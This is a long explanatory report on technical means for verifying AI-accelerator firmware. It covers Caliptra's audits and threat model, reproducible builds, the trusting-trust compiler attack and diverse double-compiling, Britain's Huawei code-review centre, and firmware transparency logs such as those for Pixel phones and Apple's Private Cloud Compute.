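Kisliakov and colleagues praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. But the code contained hundreds of sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its checks, and the consultants had too little time to read them all. They also had to use an outdated version of one of the standards that Caliptra follows, because the standards body had restricted the current draft to its members.

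The five Skipjack reviewers also spent 30 person-days in meetings, although they did more work between meetings. The main difference is that NCC Group could publish more detail. Its 71-page report explains each flaw and often links to the code that fixed it, so a sceptical reader can check the fix or continue the review where the consultants stopped.

The project's 2025 slides describe the RTL, ROM and firmware as audited under the same Open Compute Project review scheme. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, adds that independent firms carry out formal verification. This proves mathematically that a property, such as "software can never read this key", holds for every possible sequence of inputs, whereas a test tries only some. It can't cover a property nobody specified or a change made after the RTL stage. The project also publishes its test code and coverage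 reports. For version 2.2, lowRISC, Google and Microsoft have been expanding the tests of individual parts, including the processor core.

Caliptra has still had bugs. NVD's *CVE-2026-11836 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in subsystem mode that could let permission to unlock debugging on one chip work on another. The practical harm is small, because an attacker would need access to the vendor's unlocking service and, as OSV's *Production Debug-Unlock Token Verification Missing Device Binding* notes, only chips sharing the same unlocking authority are affected. But the flaw is in both the firmware and the ROM, including ROM 2.0.0, so any chip already made with that ROM will keep it.

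Caspia, which sells automated checking tools, claims on SemiWiki that its software found 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority items in Caliptra's 300,000 lines of RTL. Caspia was advertising its product, and items flagged by a tool often turn out to be harmless. Still, the company needed no permission to run the analysis, and others can repeat it.

Caliptra also has a trademark, which could help because its Apache 2.0 licence lets vendors change the design. Ideally, a chip bearing the name would contain the published block unchanged. The slides list the trademark as a form of compliance, alongside security reviews and a US government cryptography standard, but don't explain what a vendor must prove or who inspects the result. The four founding companies decide on trademark licences. Two of them sell processors and two buy them in very large numbers, so they have some reason to check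 each other, but no regulator or foreign customer has a vote. A regulator would want any trademark audit to compare the RTL with the files sent to the foundry, not just with the vendor's source code.

### What the specification leaves to the vendor

Caliptra's threat model covers an attacker who has the chip and can probe its pins, disturb its power supply, heat it or record its electromagnetic signals. It excludes attacks that remove the package or the layers of the chip beneath. The specification mentions that an expert might read the fuses this way and suggests shielding them, but the vendor has to design the shield.

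Even for attacks that leave the package intact, countermeasures are strongly recommended but not required. Kisliakov and colleagues found that the firmware's defences against deliberately induced faults were incomplete. They compared adding such defences one function at a time to "whack-a-mole", and recommended sensors or similar protection in the hardware. Software that only makes each attempt less likely to succeed isn't enough, because an owner with years of access can repeat an attack until it works.

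The specification also excludes the foundry's components, analog circuits, physical design, certification, and the testing and initial setup of finished chips. Two vendors could use identical Caliptra RTL and produce chips that differ greatly in how well they resist laboratory attacks. As in OpenTitan, the random number generator depends partly on analog parts that the public can't inspect.

Anyone who controls the vendor's certificate authority could certify false keys. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker in the supply chain could also slip a false request into the certification queue. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests, which version 1.0 didn't. The specification leaves production-line security to the vendor and says that vendors have good reason to take care, since they use the same identities for handling returned chips and for confidential computing. That gives vendors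 a reason to guard against thieves and careless contractors, but it doesn't help if a government orders the vendor to issue a false certificate.

### Why Caliptra suits a cloud operator better than a regulator

Google lists three kinds of attacker that its hardware has to withstand: employees or contractors with physical access to the machines, employees with access to the software, and outsiders who break in over the network. All three are trying to harm Google or its customers. Google owns the machines, controls the building, has metal detectors to catch stolen drives, and can remove a suspicious server.

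Caliptra's exclusions are reasonable in that setting. A dishonest technician may have a few minutes with a server but probably could not dissolve a processor's package unnoticed. Google can register each chip's local identity on arrival, keep a list of approved hashes and require firmware to be signed with its own key. If a chip fails attestation, everyone who controls the data centre wants to know why.

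A regulator has none of these advantages when the suspect is the chip's owner. The owner can take a chip to a laboratory and report it as broken. A state could use up many chips learning how to extract one device secret, and the threat model does not guarantee protection against attacks that start by opening the package. The owner can also unplug a chip, and the regulator then has to decide whether it went silent because of cheating or maintenance.

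The regulator could still use parts of the system. An inspector might burn random numbers into each chip before delivery and record the chip's local identity, as a careful owner would. This would protect against a seed copied at the factory, but not against an owner who later opened the chip. Caliptra would also make it much harder to cheat remotely with altered firmware. That might be enough against a company that wouldn't risk losing its supply of chips by physically attacking them. Against a determined state, the regulator would also need enclosures that reveal tampering and inspectors to check them.

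An owner who suspects the vendor gets more from the design. The local identity, the owner's signature and the public source code each reduce how much the owner has to take on trust, but only for the block itself, which is a very small part of an accelerator.

### The open share of an accelerator

*Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, a Microsoft presentation (Kelly, 2025), lists the complete Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, plus 521 KB and 64 KB of memory. Nearly a third of the gates belong to an engine for post-quantum cryptography. For comparison, Constellation Research reports in *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs* that the MI455X has 320 billion transistors. AMD hasn't said that the MI455X contains Caliptra, so the calculation below uses a hypothetical accelerator of that size with one copy.

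Gate counts usually refer to a simple two-input gate, which takes four transistors:

1,640,145 × 4 ≈ 6.6 million transistors

Each bit of ordinary on-chip memory takes six transistors. With 1,024 bytes to the kilobyte,

585 × 1,024 × 8 × 6 ≈ 28.8 million transistors

| What counts as open | Transistors | Share of 320 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic only | 6.6 million | 0.002%, or 1 in 49,000 |
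| Logic and memory | 35.3 million | 0.011%, or 1 in 9,100 |

The first figure is arguably fairer, because the memory cells come from the foundry and only their arrangement is public. Both figures leave out Caliptra's ROM, fuses and analog parts. They also rest on the assumption that the rest of the accelerator is closed, which is roughly true of hardware on sale today. The MI455X package contains several pieces of silicon, and a vendor might put a copy of Caliptra in each. Ten copies would raise the larger figure to only 0.11%.

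SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* cites an engineer's estimate that the block takes up well under one square millimetre on a 7-nanometre-class process. The largest single chip that standard lithography can print is a little over 800 square millimetres, so Caliptra would take up less than about 0.12% of such a chip. The estimate predates version 2, which is larger, but newer processes also pack transistors more tightly.

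A root of trust should be small because reviewers can examine a small design more thoroughly, and its keys matter far more than their area suggests. But Caliptra gets nearly all its information from the closed part of the chip, which is a problem for governance. The surrounding chip's logic supplies the signal that debugging is locked, and its firmware supplies most of the hashes. A licence that limits computation would depend on counters in the accelerator's circuits. Caliptra could correctly attest that the approved governance firmware was running while a closed counter recorded only half of the work.

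## Matching source code to shipped firmware: reproducible builds and Huawei's review centre in Britain

Caliptra can give a regulator a hash of the governance firmware on a chip, but the hash doesn't show what the firmware does. To find that out, reviewers read the source code, which is in a language such as C or Rust. A compiler translates this into the machine code that the chip runs, which lacks the comments and most of the names that help people follow the source. Specialists can study machine code directly, but the work is slow and they are more likely to miss something.

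A dishonest vendor could therefore show reviewers clean source code and ship firmware built from a different version. An intruder could also alter the program during compilation without the vendor noticing. In 2020 investigators discovered an attack of this kind at SolarWinds, a US company that sells network management software. Malware on the company's build machine had swapped in altered source code during compilation, and SolarWinds had signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers. Reviewing the company's own copy of the source would not have revealed the change.

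A reproducible build lets reviewers compile the source themselves and check that they get the shipped file, bit for bit.

### Getting the same file twice

Ordinary compilation often fails this test even when everyone is honest. 3mdeb's *Reproducible builds* (2019), a post by a firmware company, lists the usual causes. The build may write the current time, the computer's name or the user's name into the file. It may use random data, or fetch the newest version of a component instead of a fixed one. These differences normally don't affect what the firmware does, but any of them changes the hash, so someone comparing hashes can't tell a harmless timestamp from a planted backdoor.

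Engineers have to find each cause and remove it.

| What varies between builds | Remedy |
| --- | --- |
| Compiler and component versions | Record the exact versions and install the same ones |
| Time of the build | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last source change |
| Names of users, computers and folders | Leave them out or use fixed names |
| Order in which the computer lists files | Sort the list first |
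| Random numbers | Use the same starting seed every time |
| The vendor's signature | Build without it, then attach a published copy |

The Yocto Project, which provides tools for building embedded Linux systems, aims for builds that produce the same output on any host system and in any folder, even years later. According to the *Reproducible Builds* chapter of its manual, the output has been identical bit for bit since release 3.1. AI chips may stay in use for years, so a regulator might well need to rebuild an old version of their firmware.

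Signatures need a separate step because outsiders don't have the signing key. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* describes a solution for kernel modules, which are pieces of the system that load separately. The developers build the modules unsigned, sign them and publish the signatures as separate files. A second build then attaches the signatures. Outsiders can repeat both builds using the published signatures and compare the complete files.

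Using fixed random numbers in a build can weaken security slightly. Linux has an option that shuffles the layout of some internal data to make attacks harder. To make such a kernel reproducible, the developers must choose the random seed in advance. If they publish the seed so that outsiders can rebuild the kernel, attackers can get it too.

Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification*, a guide to checking open firmware for laptops, gives an example in which the hash of the rebuilt image differs from that of the official release. The user then runs a tool that compares the two images. A difference confined to the signature would be harmless, but the vendor would have to explain any difference in the code.

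### How much of Debian people can rebuild

The method works for most of Debian, a free operating system based on Linux and maintained mostly by volunteers. The test page of Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes the practice, lists 36,285 of 37,679 source packages (96.3%) in the next Debian release as reproducible on ordinary PC processors. Another 761 produced differing files, and 490 failed to build.

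The project gets these figures by building each package twice under deliberately different conditions. Matching results show that the package can be reproduced, but neither copy is the file that Debian's users download. A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, checks those files by monitoring the official packages and trying to rebuild them, according to the February report from Reproducible Builds (2026). It relies on records of the tools used in each official build, in a format that Debian developers designed in 2014. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, likens these records to a software bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a product. By May 2026 the service could reproduce about 98% of the packages that are the same for every type of processor.

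A regulator would need this second kind of test, since a vendor could have a perfectly reproducible build process and still ship something else.

In May 2026 Debian's release team made reproducibility a requirement. Its software now keeps new packages out of the next release if a rebuild service can't reproduce them, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can request exceptions, but they have to explain why they can't fix the problem (Debian, 2026).

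The result also depends on who does the rebuilding. In June, kpcyrd (2026) reported in *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* that all the packages in a basic container image of Debian's development version were reproducible. The debian-repro-status tool can query several rebuilding services at once, but kpcyrd hesitated to add a count of the parties that had confirmed each package. One person can run several services, so a high count might mean little. For governance firmware, the rebuilders should include parties that distrust each other, such as the regulator, a large chip owner and a rival government.

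Debian's volunteers can build more than 36,000 packages reproducibly, so a company worth trillions of dollars can probably afford to do the same for the few programs that make up its governance firmware.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

A matching rebuild is less convincing if everyone used the same compromised compiler, because they would all get the same compromised file. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described this problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He explained how he changed a C compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program.

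Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen that change, so Thompson added a second one, which made the compiler detect when it was compiling its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. He compiled this altered source once, installed the result and restored the original source. The source of both the login program and the compiler was then clean, but recompiling the compiler with the installed version produced another compromised one.

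Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code. His example was a compiler, but he noted that other tools that handle programs, and even a processor's microcode, could be used for the same attack. The malicious change would be harder to detect at lower levels.

The attack is harder to maintain than to start. The hidden code has to keep recognising its targets while programmers rewrite them, and it must never cause a fault that leads someone to examine the machine code. It is still worth ruling out for AI chips, because a state that wanted to disable another country's controls could sustain the effort.

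Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offers a test. It needs a second compiler, preferably from unrelated developers. Let A be the suspect compiler's program file, s its source code and T the second compiler, and write X(s) for the file that compiler X produces from s. The tester compiles the source twice:

B₁ = T(s)

B₂ = B₁(s)

B₁ will not match A, because T translates code differently. But if A contains no hidden code, B₁ and A come from the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input. If A was also built with itself, then A(s) = A, so B₁(s), which is B₂, should equal A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's hidden code, B₂ will lack it, because A had no part in making B₂, and the files will differ. If an earlier version built A, the tester uses that version's source in the first step.

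The test works only under certain assumptions:

- T compiles s correctly and contains no hidden code that would affect this particular compilation.
- The compiler described by s always gives the same output for the same input.
- The computer that runs the test, including its comparison tool, doesn't falsify the result.
- The tester has the complete source and the compiler file that people actually use.

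Wheeler's method relies on T instead of A, but T doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. It could be slow, produce poor code or even contain a backdoor aimed at some other program. The tester can also repeat the check with several compilers, and an attacker would then have to corrupt all of them in compatible ways. Wheeler gives a formal proof and tries the method on four compilers, including one that was deliberately corrupted and the large, widely used GCC.

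A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but that source could still contain a backdoor that reviewers missed. A mismatch needs investigation, though it may have an innocent cause, such as a timestamp.

For Caliptra, the test would have to cover the Rust compiler, which is written in Rust and normally built with an earlier version of itself. An independent compiler, mrustc, is written in C++ and can build some versions of the Rust compiler, so the test is possible but would take more work than for C, which has several mature compilers.

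### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Both projects publish most of what an outsider would need to rebuild their official firmware bit for bit, but there doesn't yet appear to be a published account of an outsider doing so.

OpenTitan's public code includes a test program, *rom_e2e_self_hash_test.c*, that contains the expected hash of the ROM for a simulator, a programmable test board and finished silicon. Comments in the file give the commands for building the ROM and displaying its hashes. The project's automated checks fail if the ROM changes and nobody updates the expected values, so its build machines evidently get consistent results. The hash covers about 32 kilobytes but leaves out a small block that records the source revision and version. According to a note in the code, checks on that block have not yet been written.

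This covers only the ROM, not the ROM extension or anything that runs later. An owner would also need Google or Nuvoton to confirm that the Chromebook chips contain this version. The test program has the chip read out its own ROM, so a chip with altered logic could return the expected contents while running something else.

Caliptra's records cover more. In April 2026, *Add release history tables and ci-tools/release/release_info.py*, by Caliptra developer swenson (2026), added tables that list every official ROM and firmware release with its exact source revision and hashes. The firmware hashes cover the first-stage and runtime code but not the signed package around that code, so an outsider can check a fresh build against them without anyone's signing key. Because the ROM includes an identifier for its source revision, the outsider has to build from exactly that revision to reproduce the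 ROM's hash.

The accompanying tool mostly downloads finished files and reads or recomputes their hashes. This confirms that the tables match the downloads, but not that the downloads were built from the source. If no finished file exists, as with ROM 1.0.3, the tool can build the release from source. Rebuilding the other releases and comparing the results looks like a small job for a regulator's engineers.

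Vendor changes are a bigger obstacle. Vendors should leave Caliptra's core firmware unmodified, but they adapt the firmware for the second processor in subsystem mode. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* promises tools for "repeatable builds" and describes the public code as a reference that companies can extend. Once a vendor extends it, outsiders need the vendor's version to reproduce the shipped file. Governance firmware for an accelerator would probably have the same problem, since it has to control circuits that the vendor keeps closed.

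### Huawei's source code in Banbury

Many vendors will refuse to publish such code but may let a government read it in private. Britain tried this with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre was meant to reduce the risk of using Huawei's equipment in national networks. Huawei owned it, but the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers.

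An Oversight Board reported on the centre every year from 2015. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The centre's new building had to satisfy both sides, so British security teams checked that it was safe for sensitive work and Huawei's headquarters approved it for storing all the company's source code (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). The auditors Ernst & Young also tested each year whether the centre could work independently of headquarters, and found no major concerns.

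It was much harder to show that the source code in Banbury matched the programs in British networks, a match the reviewers called "binary equivalence". According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), HCSEC first tried in 2011 and failed. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code and the systems used to build it, and it appears to have supplied full code since 2017. For at least its first six years, then, the centre's cleared experts could not match the code they read to the equipment in use.

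The HCSEC Oversight Board's reports, up to and including the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), show that results improved later.

| Year reviewed | Product evaluations | Source matched to shipped programs | Board's findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 39 | One product | Limited assurance; no material progress on earlier problems |
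| 2019 | 42 | Eight product builds | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | Progress in line with expectations | Specific faults fixed; no overall improvement in quality |

Even in 2019, each match was a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of Huawei's build process, so the NCSC doubted that the matching would last. Four British operators also used five versions of the same 5G base station that year, and HCSEC had to examine each one. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so HCSEC couldn't use reviews done in other countries.

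The reviewers did find critical vulnerabilities in fixed-line equipment in 2019, and operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action". Huawei's fix added a command that could switch off other protections. Its products also contained an old operating system that was about to lose mainstream support, and by the end of the year Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and didn't believe the Chinese state had caused them.

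The board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks, mainly because of poor engineering. The lack of matches between source code and shipped firmware weakened that assurance further, because a review that found no faults would have proved little about the deployed equipment. Finding faults was still useful, since the NCSC could direct Huawei to repair them.

### New suppliers and the decision to remove Huawei

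In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies. HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the list, so the centre had trouble obtaining some testing tools. Huawei began to replace American components with parts designed elsewhere. When HCSEC started to examine the modified products in late 2019, it found that it would need to put more effort into hardware to reach the same level of confidence. The board warned that this could limit how many Huawei products Britain could use.

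In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, requiring chip factories anywhere in the world to get a US licence to make Huawei-designed chips if they used certain American equipment or software. On 14 July the British government announced that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, explained that the new sanctions had made Huawei's supply chain so uncertain that the government, on the NCSC's advice, could no longer be confident of the security of the company's future 5G equipment.

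This may not have been the only reason, because the US government and some members of Britain's governing party had spent months pressing for a ban. But it fits what HCSEC had begun to see in the hardware. The HCSEC Oversight Board had no input into the decision, and the British government didn't accuse Huawei of planting a backdoor.

By then the centre had nine years of experience and had finally begun to match source code to programs, but Britain could learn little from either about chips that Huawei had not yet chosen. A government that reviewed Nvidia's firmware would have a similar problem if Nvidia changed foundries or bought a licensed block from a new supplier, because the hardware could change while the firmware stayed the same.

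### Closed rooms and public code

Other vendors have given foreign governments private access to their source code to reassure them. Microsoft has let governments inspect Windows source code under a formal programme since 2003, the year China joined. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened a review centre in Zurich in 2018, after the United States ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products. In 2024 the US government also banned new sales to American customers, arguing that the Russian government could give Kaspersky orders. Reviewing existing code cannot rule out that risk.

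Closed review has some advantages over public review. HCSEC's staff could read code that Huawei would never have published, and they tested it on equipment set up like the operators' networks. The NCSC set the programme of work with the operators, so HCSEC examined the important products, whereas published code may attract no careful readers. HCSEC could also control who learned of a flaw. It normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of one serious problem while the operators protected themselves.

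But the arrangement depended on Huawei's continued cooperation. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board. The centre had only about 39 staff, and its detailed findings went to Huawei, the NCSC and the operators. Another government could read the board's conclusions but couldn't check or continue the work, whereas anyone can check and continue the Caliptra audit in NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment*.

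For AI chips, Nvidia could combine the two approaches by publishing the source of its governance firmware and letting governments read the closed firmware around it in private. It would have to supply the full code and build tools from the start, ensure that every release can be rebuilt to match the shipped file, and ship the same version to all countries. Reviewers in Washington and Beijing could then rebuild each release separately and compare hashes. If their hashes matched each other and that of the shipped file, each side would know that the other had examined the same program, even if they never exchanged any code.

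## Public logs of shipped software: Google's Pixel phones and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Matching rebuilds in Washington and Beijing show that both governments received the same file, but the vendor could still have signed others. As with OpenTitan's ROM extension, a vendor could sign a special version for one customer's chips, and reviewers elsewhere would never receive a copy. A government might order the vendor to do this, or someone who stole the signing key might do it without the vendor's knowledge.

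A transparency log is a public list of releases. Its operator can add entries but can't secretly change or delete old ones. If chips accept only firmware that is on the list, a special version for one customer must also be on it, where the customer or a rival government can find it.

The technique comes from the web, where browsers use certificates to tell a bank's real site from a fake one. Certificate Transparency requires the organisations that issue certificates to publish them in logs. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* credits Certificate Transparency with greatly reducing the number of wrongly issued certificates.

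### A list that nobody can quietly edit

Logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, so a device can check one entry with a short proof instead of downloading the whole list. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* sets out the method for web certificates, and firmware logs work in much the same way.

A log might have eight entries, each containing the hash of one firmware release. The operator hashes every entry to get h₁ to h₈, then hashes these in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until only the root, h₁₋₈, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root and the number of entries, and publishes the result as a signed tree head.

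An inclusion proof shows that the tree contains a particular entry. For entry 3, the operator supplies h₄, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₈, and the person checking computes

h₃ = H(entry 3)

h₃₋₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₋₂ ‖ h₃₋₄)

h₁₋₈ = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

If the last value equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. To forge a proof for a missing entry, an attacker would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

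The proof contains one hash per level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log with 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) has 20 levels, so a proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The hashes of all the entries would take about 34 million bytes. Doubling the log would add only 32 bytes to the proof.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose someone saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies h₅₋₈, and the checker computes H(saved root ‖ h₅₋₈). If this equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes need more hashes, but the proof stays about as short as an inclusion proof.

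### Split views and witnesses

Both kinds of proof depend on a signed root, and a dishonest operator could sign two different roots. It could show the targeted customer a tree that includes the special firmware and show everyone else a tree without it. Both trees would have valid signatures, and every proof would work within its own tree. Glasklar Teknik, a company that works on a logging system called Sigsum, calls this a split-view attack in *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey*.

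The operator would then have to keep the two audiences apart permanently, because no consistency proof can connect the two trees. If a member of each audience ever compared tree heads of the same size, the operator's signatures on the conflicting heads would prove the fraud.

Witnesses routinely make this comparison. A witness is an independent party that stores the latest tree head it has verified from a log. Under the specification *tlog witness*, the log sends each new tree head to its witnesses with a consistency proof. A witness checks the proof against its stored tree head and returns a timestamped signature, called a cosignature. Devices can then require several cosignatures before trusting an inclusion proof, as a companion specification, *tlog cosignature*, recommends.

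According to a 2022 message on Sigsum's mailing list, a cosignature from one witness doesn't rule out a split view, only that nobody has shown one to that witness. If a device requires signatures from any N of M witnesses, any two groups of N have at least 2N − M members in common. With seven witnesses and a quorum of five, a split view would require at least three witnesses to sign both histories, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

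This protection depends on people using the same set of witnesses. A later message on Sigsum's list describes a device and a monitor (someone who watches the log for bad entries) that trust entirely different witnesses. The log could show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. The message calls this case "somewhat pathologic", but it is likely in AI governance. If American chips trusted only American witnesses and Chinese inspectors trusted only Chinese ones, the signatures would not show that the chips and the inspectors had seen the same log.

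Witnesses must also be independent in practice. transparency.dev's post *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reported that custodians around the world held 15 units of ArmoredWitness, an open-source witness device. But a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network and stakes its reputation on it. According to the post, the system needs more independent organisations running witnesses.

### Two logs already in use

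Google keeps a log for its Pixel phones, and Apple keeps one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac.

| | Pixel phones | Private Cloud Compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the log records | A name and a hash for each factory image | Measurements of all code that runs on the servers |
| What outsiders can inspect | The images, and the source of Android's open parts | Software images, and the source of selected parts |
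| Who runs the log | Google | Apple |
| Who enforces it | Nobody automatically; owners can check by hand | The user's device, before it sends data |

Google announced its log in *Pixel Binary Transparency* (August 2023). The log covers the factory images (the complete system software) of the Pixel 6 and later phones. Each entry contains the build's name and a hash of the data that Android's secure boot uses to check the system. The phone itself boots any system with a valid signature, whether or not it is in the log. To check the log, an owner has to connect the phone to a computer, read out the two values and run a program that prints "OK" or "FAILURE". Few owners are likely to bother, and a malicious system could presumably report the official image's hash instead of its own. Google also offers a more thorough procedure.

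The log is most useful against a stolen signing key. Adding an entry is a separate process from signing, so a thief with only the key could sign an image but couldn't get it into the log. The log protects less well against Google itself. *Pixel Binary Transparency*, Google's overview page for the log, says owners can trust a logged image because Google audits the code before release. An owner who suspects Google still gets a permanent record that Google released the image, and outsiders can download the image and study it.

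In 2026 Google extended logging to its own Android apps and to system modules that it updates separately, starting with releases after 1 May. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent", because a signed file might be an internal test build or the work of a rogue employee. It also promises that any one-off version will be detectable. Detection requires somebody to compare the targeted phone's software with the log, and the phone's user may have no reason to do so.

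Apple made the comparison automatic. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, explains how a phone decides which servers may read a request:

1. Each server attests to its software, signing with a key that Apple certified after inspecting the hardware.
2. The phone checks the certificate and looks for the server's measurements among the releases in the public log.
3. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only this server and a few others that passed can decrypt it.

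A server running unlogged software never receives a request it can decrypt, even if Apple has signed the software. Apple could run a special version in its own data centre, but it would have to log that version before using it to obtain anyone's data.

Outsiders can inspect the software itself as well as a list of hashes. Apple promised to publish every production image, and it released tools that let researchers run the server software on their own Macs. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also announced source code for several components, under a limited-use licence, and rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. A way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover earns up to $100,000. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's commentary from when the system was new, relayed the cryptographer Matthew Green's doubt about which machine-learning code and binaries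 Apple would release. Apple went on to release binaries for the production software but source for only selected parts. Researchers must therefore study much of it as machine code, and they can't rebuild all of it.

Two limits remain. Apple has up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, unless a relevant update comes out sooner. Until then, servers can run software whose hash is public but whose contents are not. Apple also supplies the program that checks the log on the user's phone. Researchers can read its source, but a company willing to send one person altered phone software could remove the check.

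Google took longer to offer outside verification for Private AI Compute, its own service for private AI processing. NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of the system, including its transparency log. For the first release, Google relied on an external auditor and promised deeper independent checks later.

### Apple's log on Nvidia hardware

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. The new servers use Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Titan, Google's security chip. This is the closest existing deployment to a log for governance firmware, because Apple sets the rules but owns neither the data centres nor the design of the AI chip.

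Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the transparency promise covers every component, from firmware to applications, and that Apple will publish all the binaries. It doesn't promise source code for Nvidia's firmware. Outsiders would know which version ran on the GPUs and could check that it was the same everywhere, but they would have to work out what the firmware does from its machine code.

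Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in this fleet, which would make it difficult to add a tampered server unnoticed. For components that could leak user data, at least two roots of trust from independent vendors must support the attestation. A regulator could copy this arrangement so that a dishonest Nvidia could not falsify a server's report alone. But a regulator has less leverage over an uncooperative owner who already has the chips than Apple has over Google, which is cooperating and whose servers Apple can stop using if it distrusts them. Apple said it would phase in the protections during a summer preview, so the announcement describes the intended system rather than the one that started in June.

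### Firmware that arrives with its own proof

A phone can look up a server in an online log, but a chip that has just powered on usually has no network connection, so the proof has to be stored with the firmware.

Android's documentation describes an earlier design of this kind, the Android Firmware Transparency Log. The manufacturer would store inclusion proofs on the phone, and the phone would check them at each boot or update without going online. The phone could hold proofs from several logs in different jurisdictions, so that no single operator or government controlled the record. If a check failed, the recommended response was only to warn the user.

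ArmoredWitness is stricter. According to ArmoredWitness' *Transparency*, each update comes in a bundle with a signed tree head, an inclusion proof and a manifest that lists the source revision, build tools and expected hash. The device checks the tree head's signature, the proof and the firmware's hash before installing the update, and rejects it if any check fails. At power-on, the bootloader checks the operating system's bundle, and the operating system checks the application's. The device also records the highest version it has run and halts if it is running an older one.

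Anyone can run a companion program that follows the log and rebuilds each release to see whether the hash matches. One gap in the documented checks is that they require the log's signature on the tree head but no cosignatures from witnesses. The device also can't update its own bootloader, and its makers admit that they could have used a secret installation tool to load firmware without these checks. They provide a separate program that custodians can use to extract the firmware and compare it with the log.

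More general tools appeared in 2026, though most are at an early stage. *boot-transparency* (2026), published in January, is a library for bootloaders that can require a quorum of signers and a set of witnesses before starting a system, but its developers label the code incomplete and non-working. In April, Möller (2026) asked for testers for a tool that runs on an open-source USB security key and works with Sigsum (*TKey sign-if-logged pre-release*). Sigsum is designed so that devices reject signatures that lack proof of logging, which lets a key's owner find every usable signature by watching the log. The software package *proof* (2026) puts an entry's position, the hashes and the signed tree head into one file that can be sent with an update.

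Larger organisations are also moving towards logging. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published by the internet standards body, sets out a common way to log signed statements about products. Microsoft has a preview service that records code signatures in an append-only log. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia, Dell, HP and Lenovo had become premier members of the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes firmware updates for machines including AI clusters and GPUs. An early witness network was already monitoring a log from that service. Nvidia's membership doesn't commit it to logging its GPU firmware, but some of the infrastructure for doing so already exists.

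### What a log would need in order to govern AI chips

A log like Pixel's would help a careful chip owner discover a special version of the firmware, but possibly only after it had run for months. To keep unlogged firmware from running at all, the chip has to require proof that the firmware is logged before it boots. If updatable firmware makes this check, the vendor could sign a replacement that omits it. Putting the check in ROM would prevent the vendor from removing it secretly, because the replacement would itself need a log entry. The check requires only 640 bytes of hashes, a few hundred bytes of conventional signatures and about 20 hash computations.

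The ROM would also need the public keys of the log and its witnesses, which creates the same problem as any permanent key. Witnesses may shut down or lose their keys during the life of a chip, and if too few remained, the chip could never accept another update. Designers could let a logged and cosigned message replace the list of witnesses, but this would put more code in the ROM, where nobody can fix bugs.

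Someone also has to read the entries, because witnesses check only how the log grows. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* points out that a log can contain lies, and compares an unexamined log to shop cameras that nobody watches. Some checks are easy to automate. Anyone can verify that a programming language's package log never gives two hashes for the same version of a package, and the same check could be run on a firmware log for each chip model. However, a monitor has to download every entry, because a log can't prove that a search has returned all the relevant ones.

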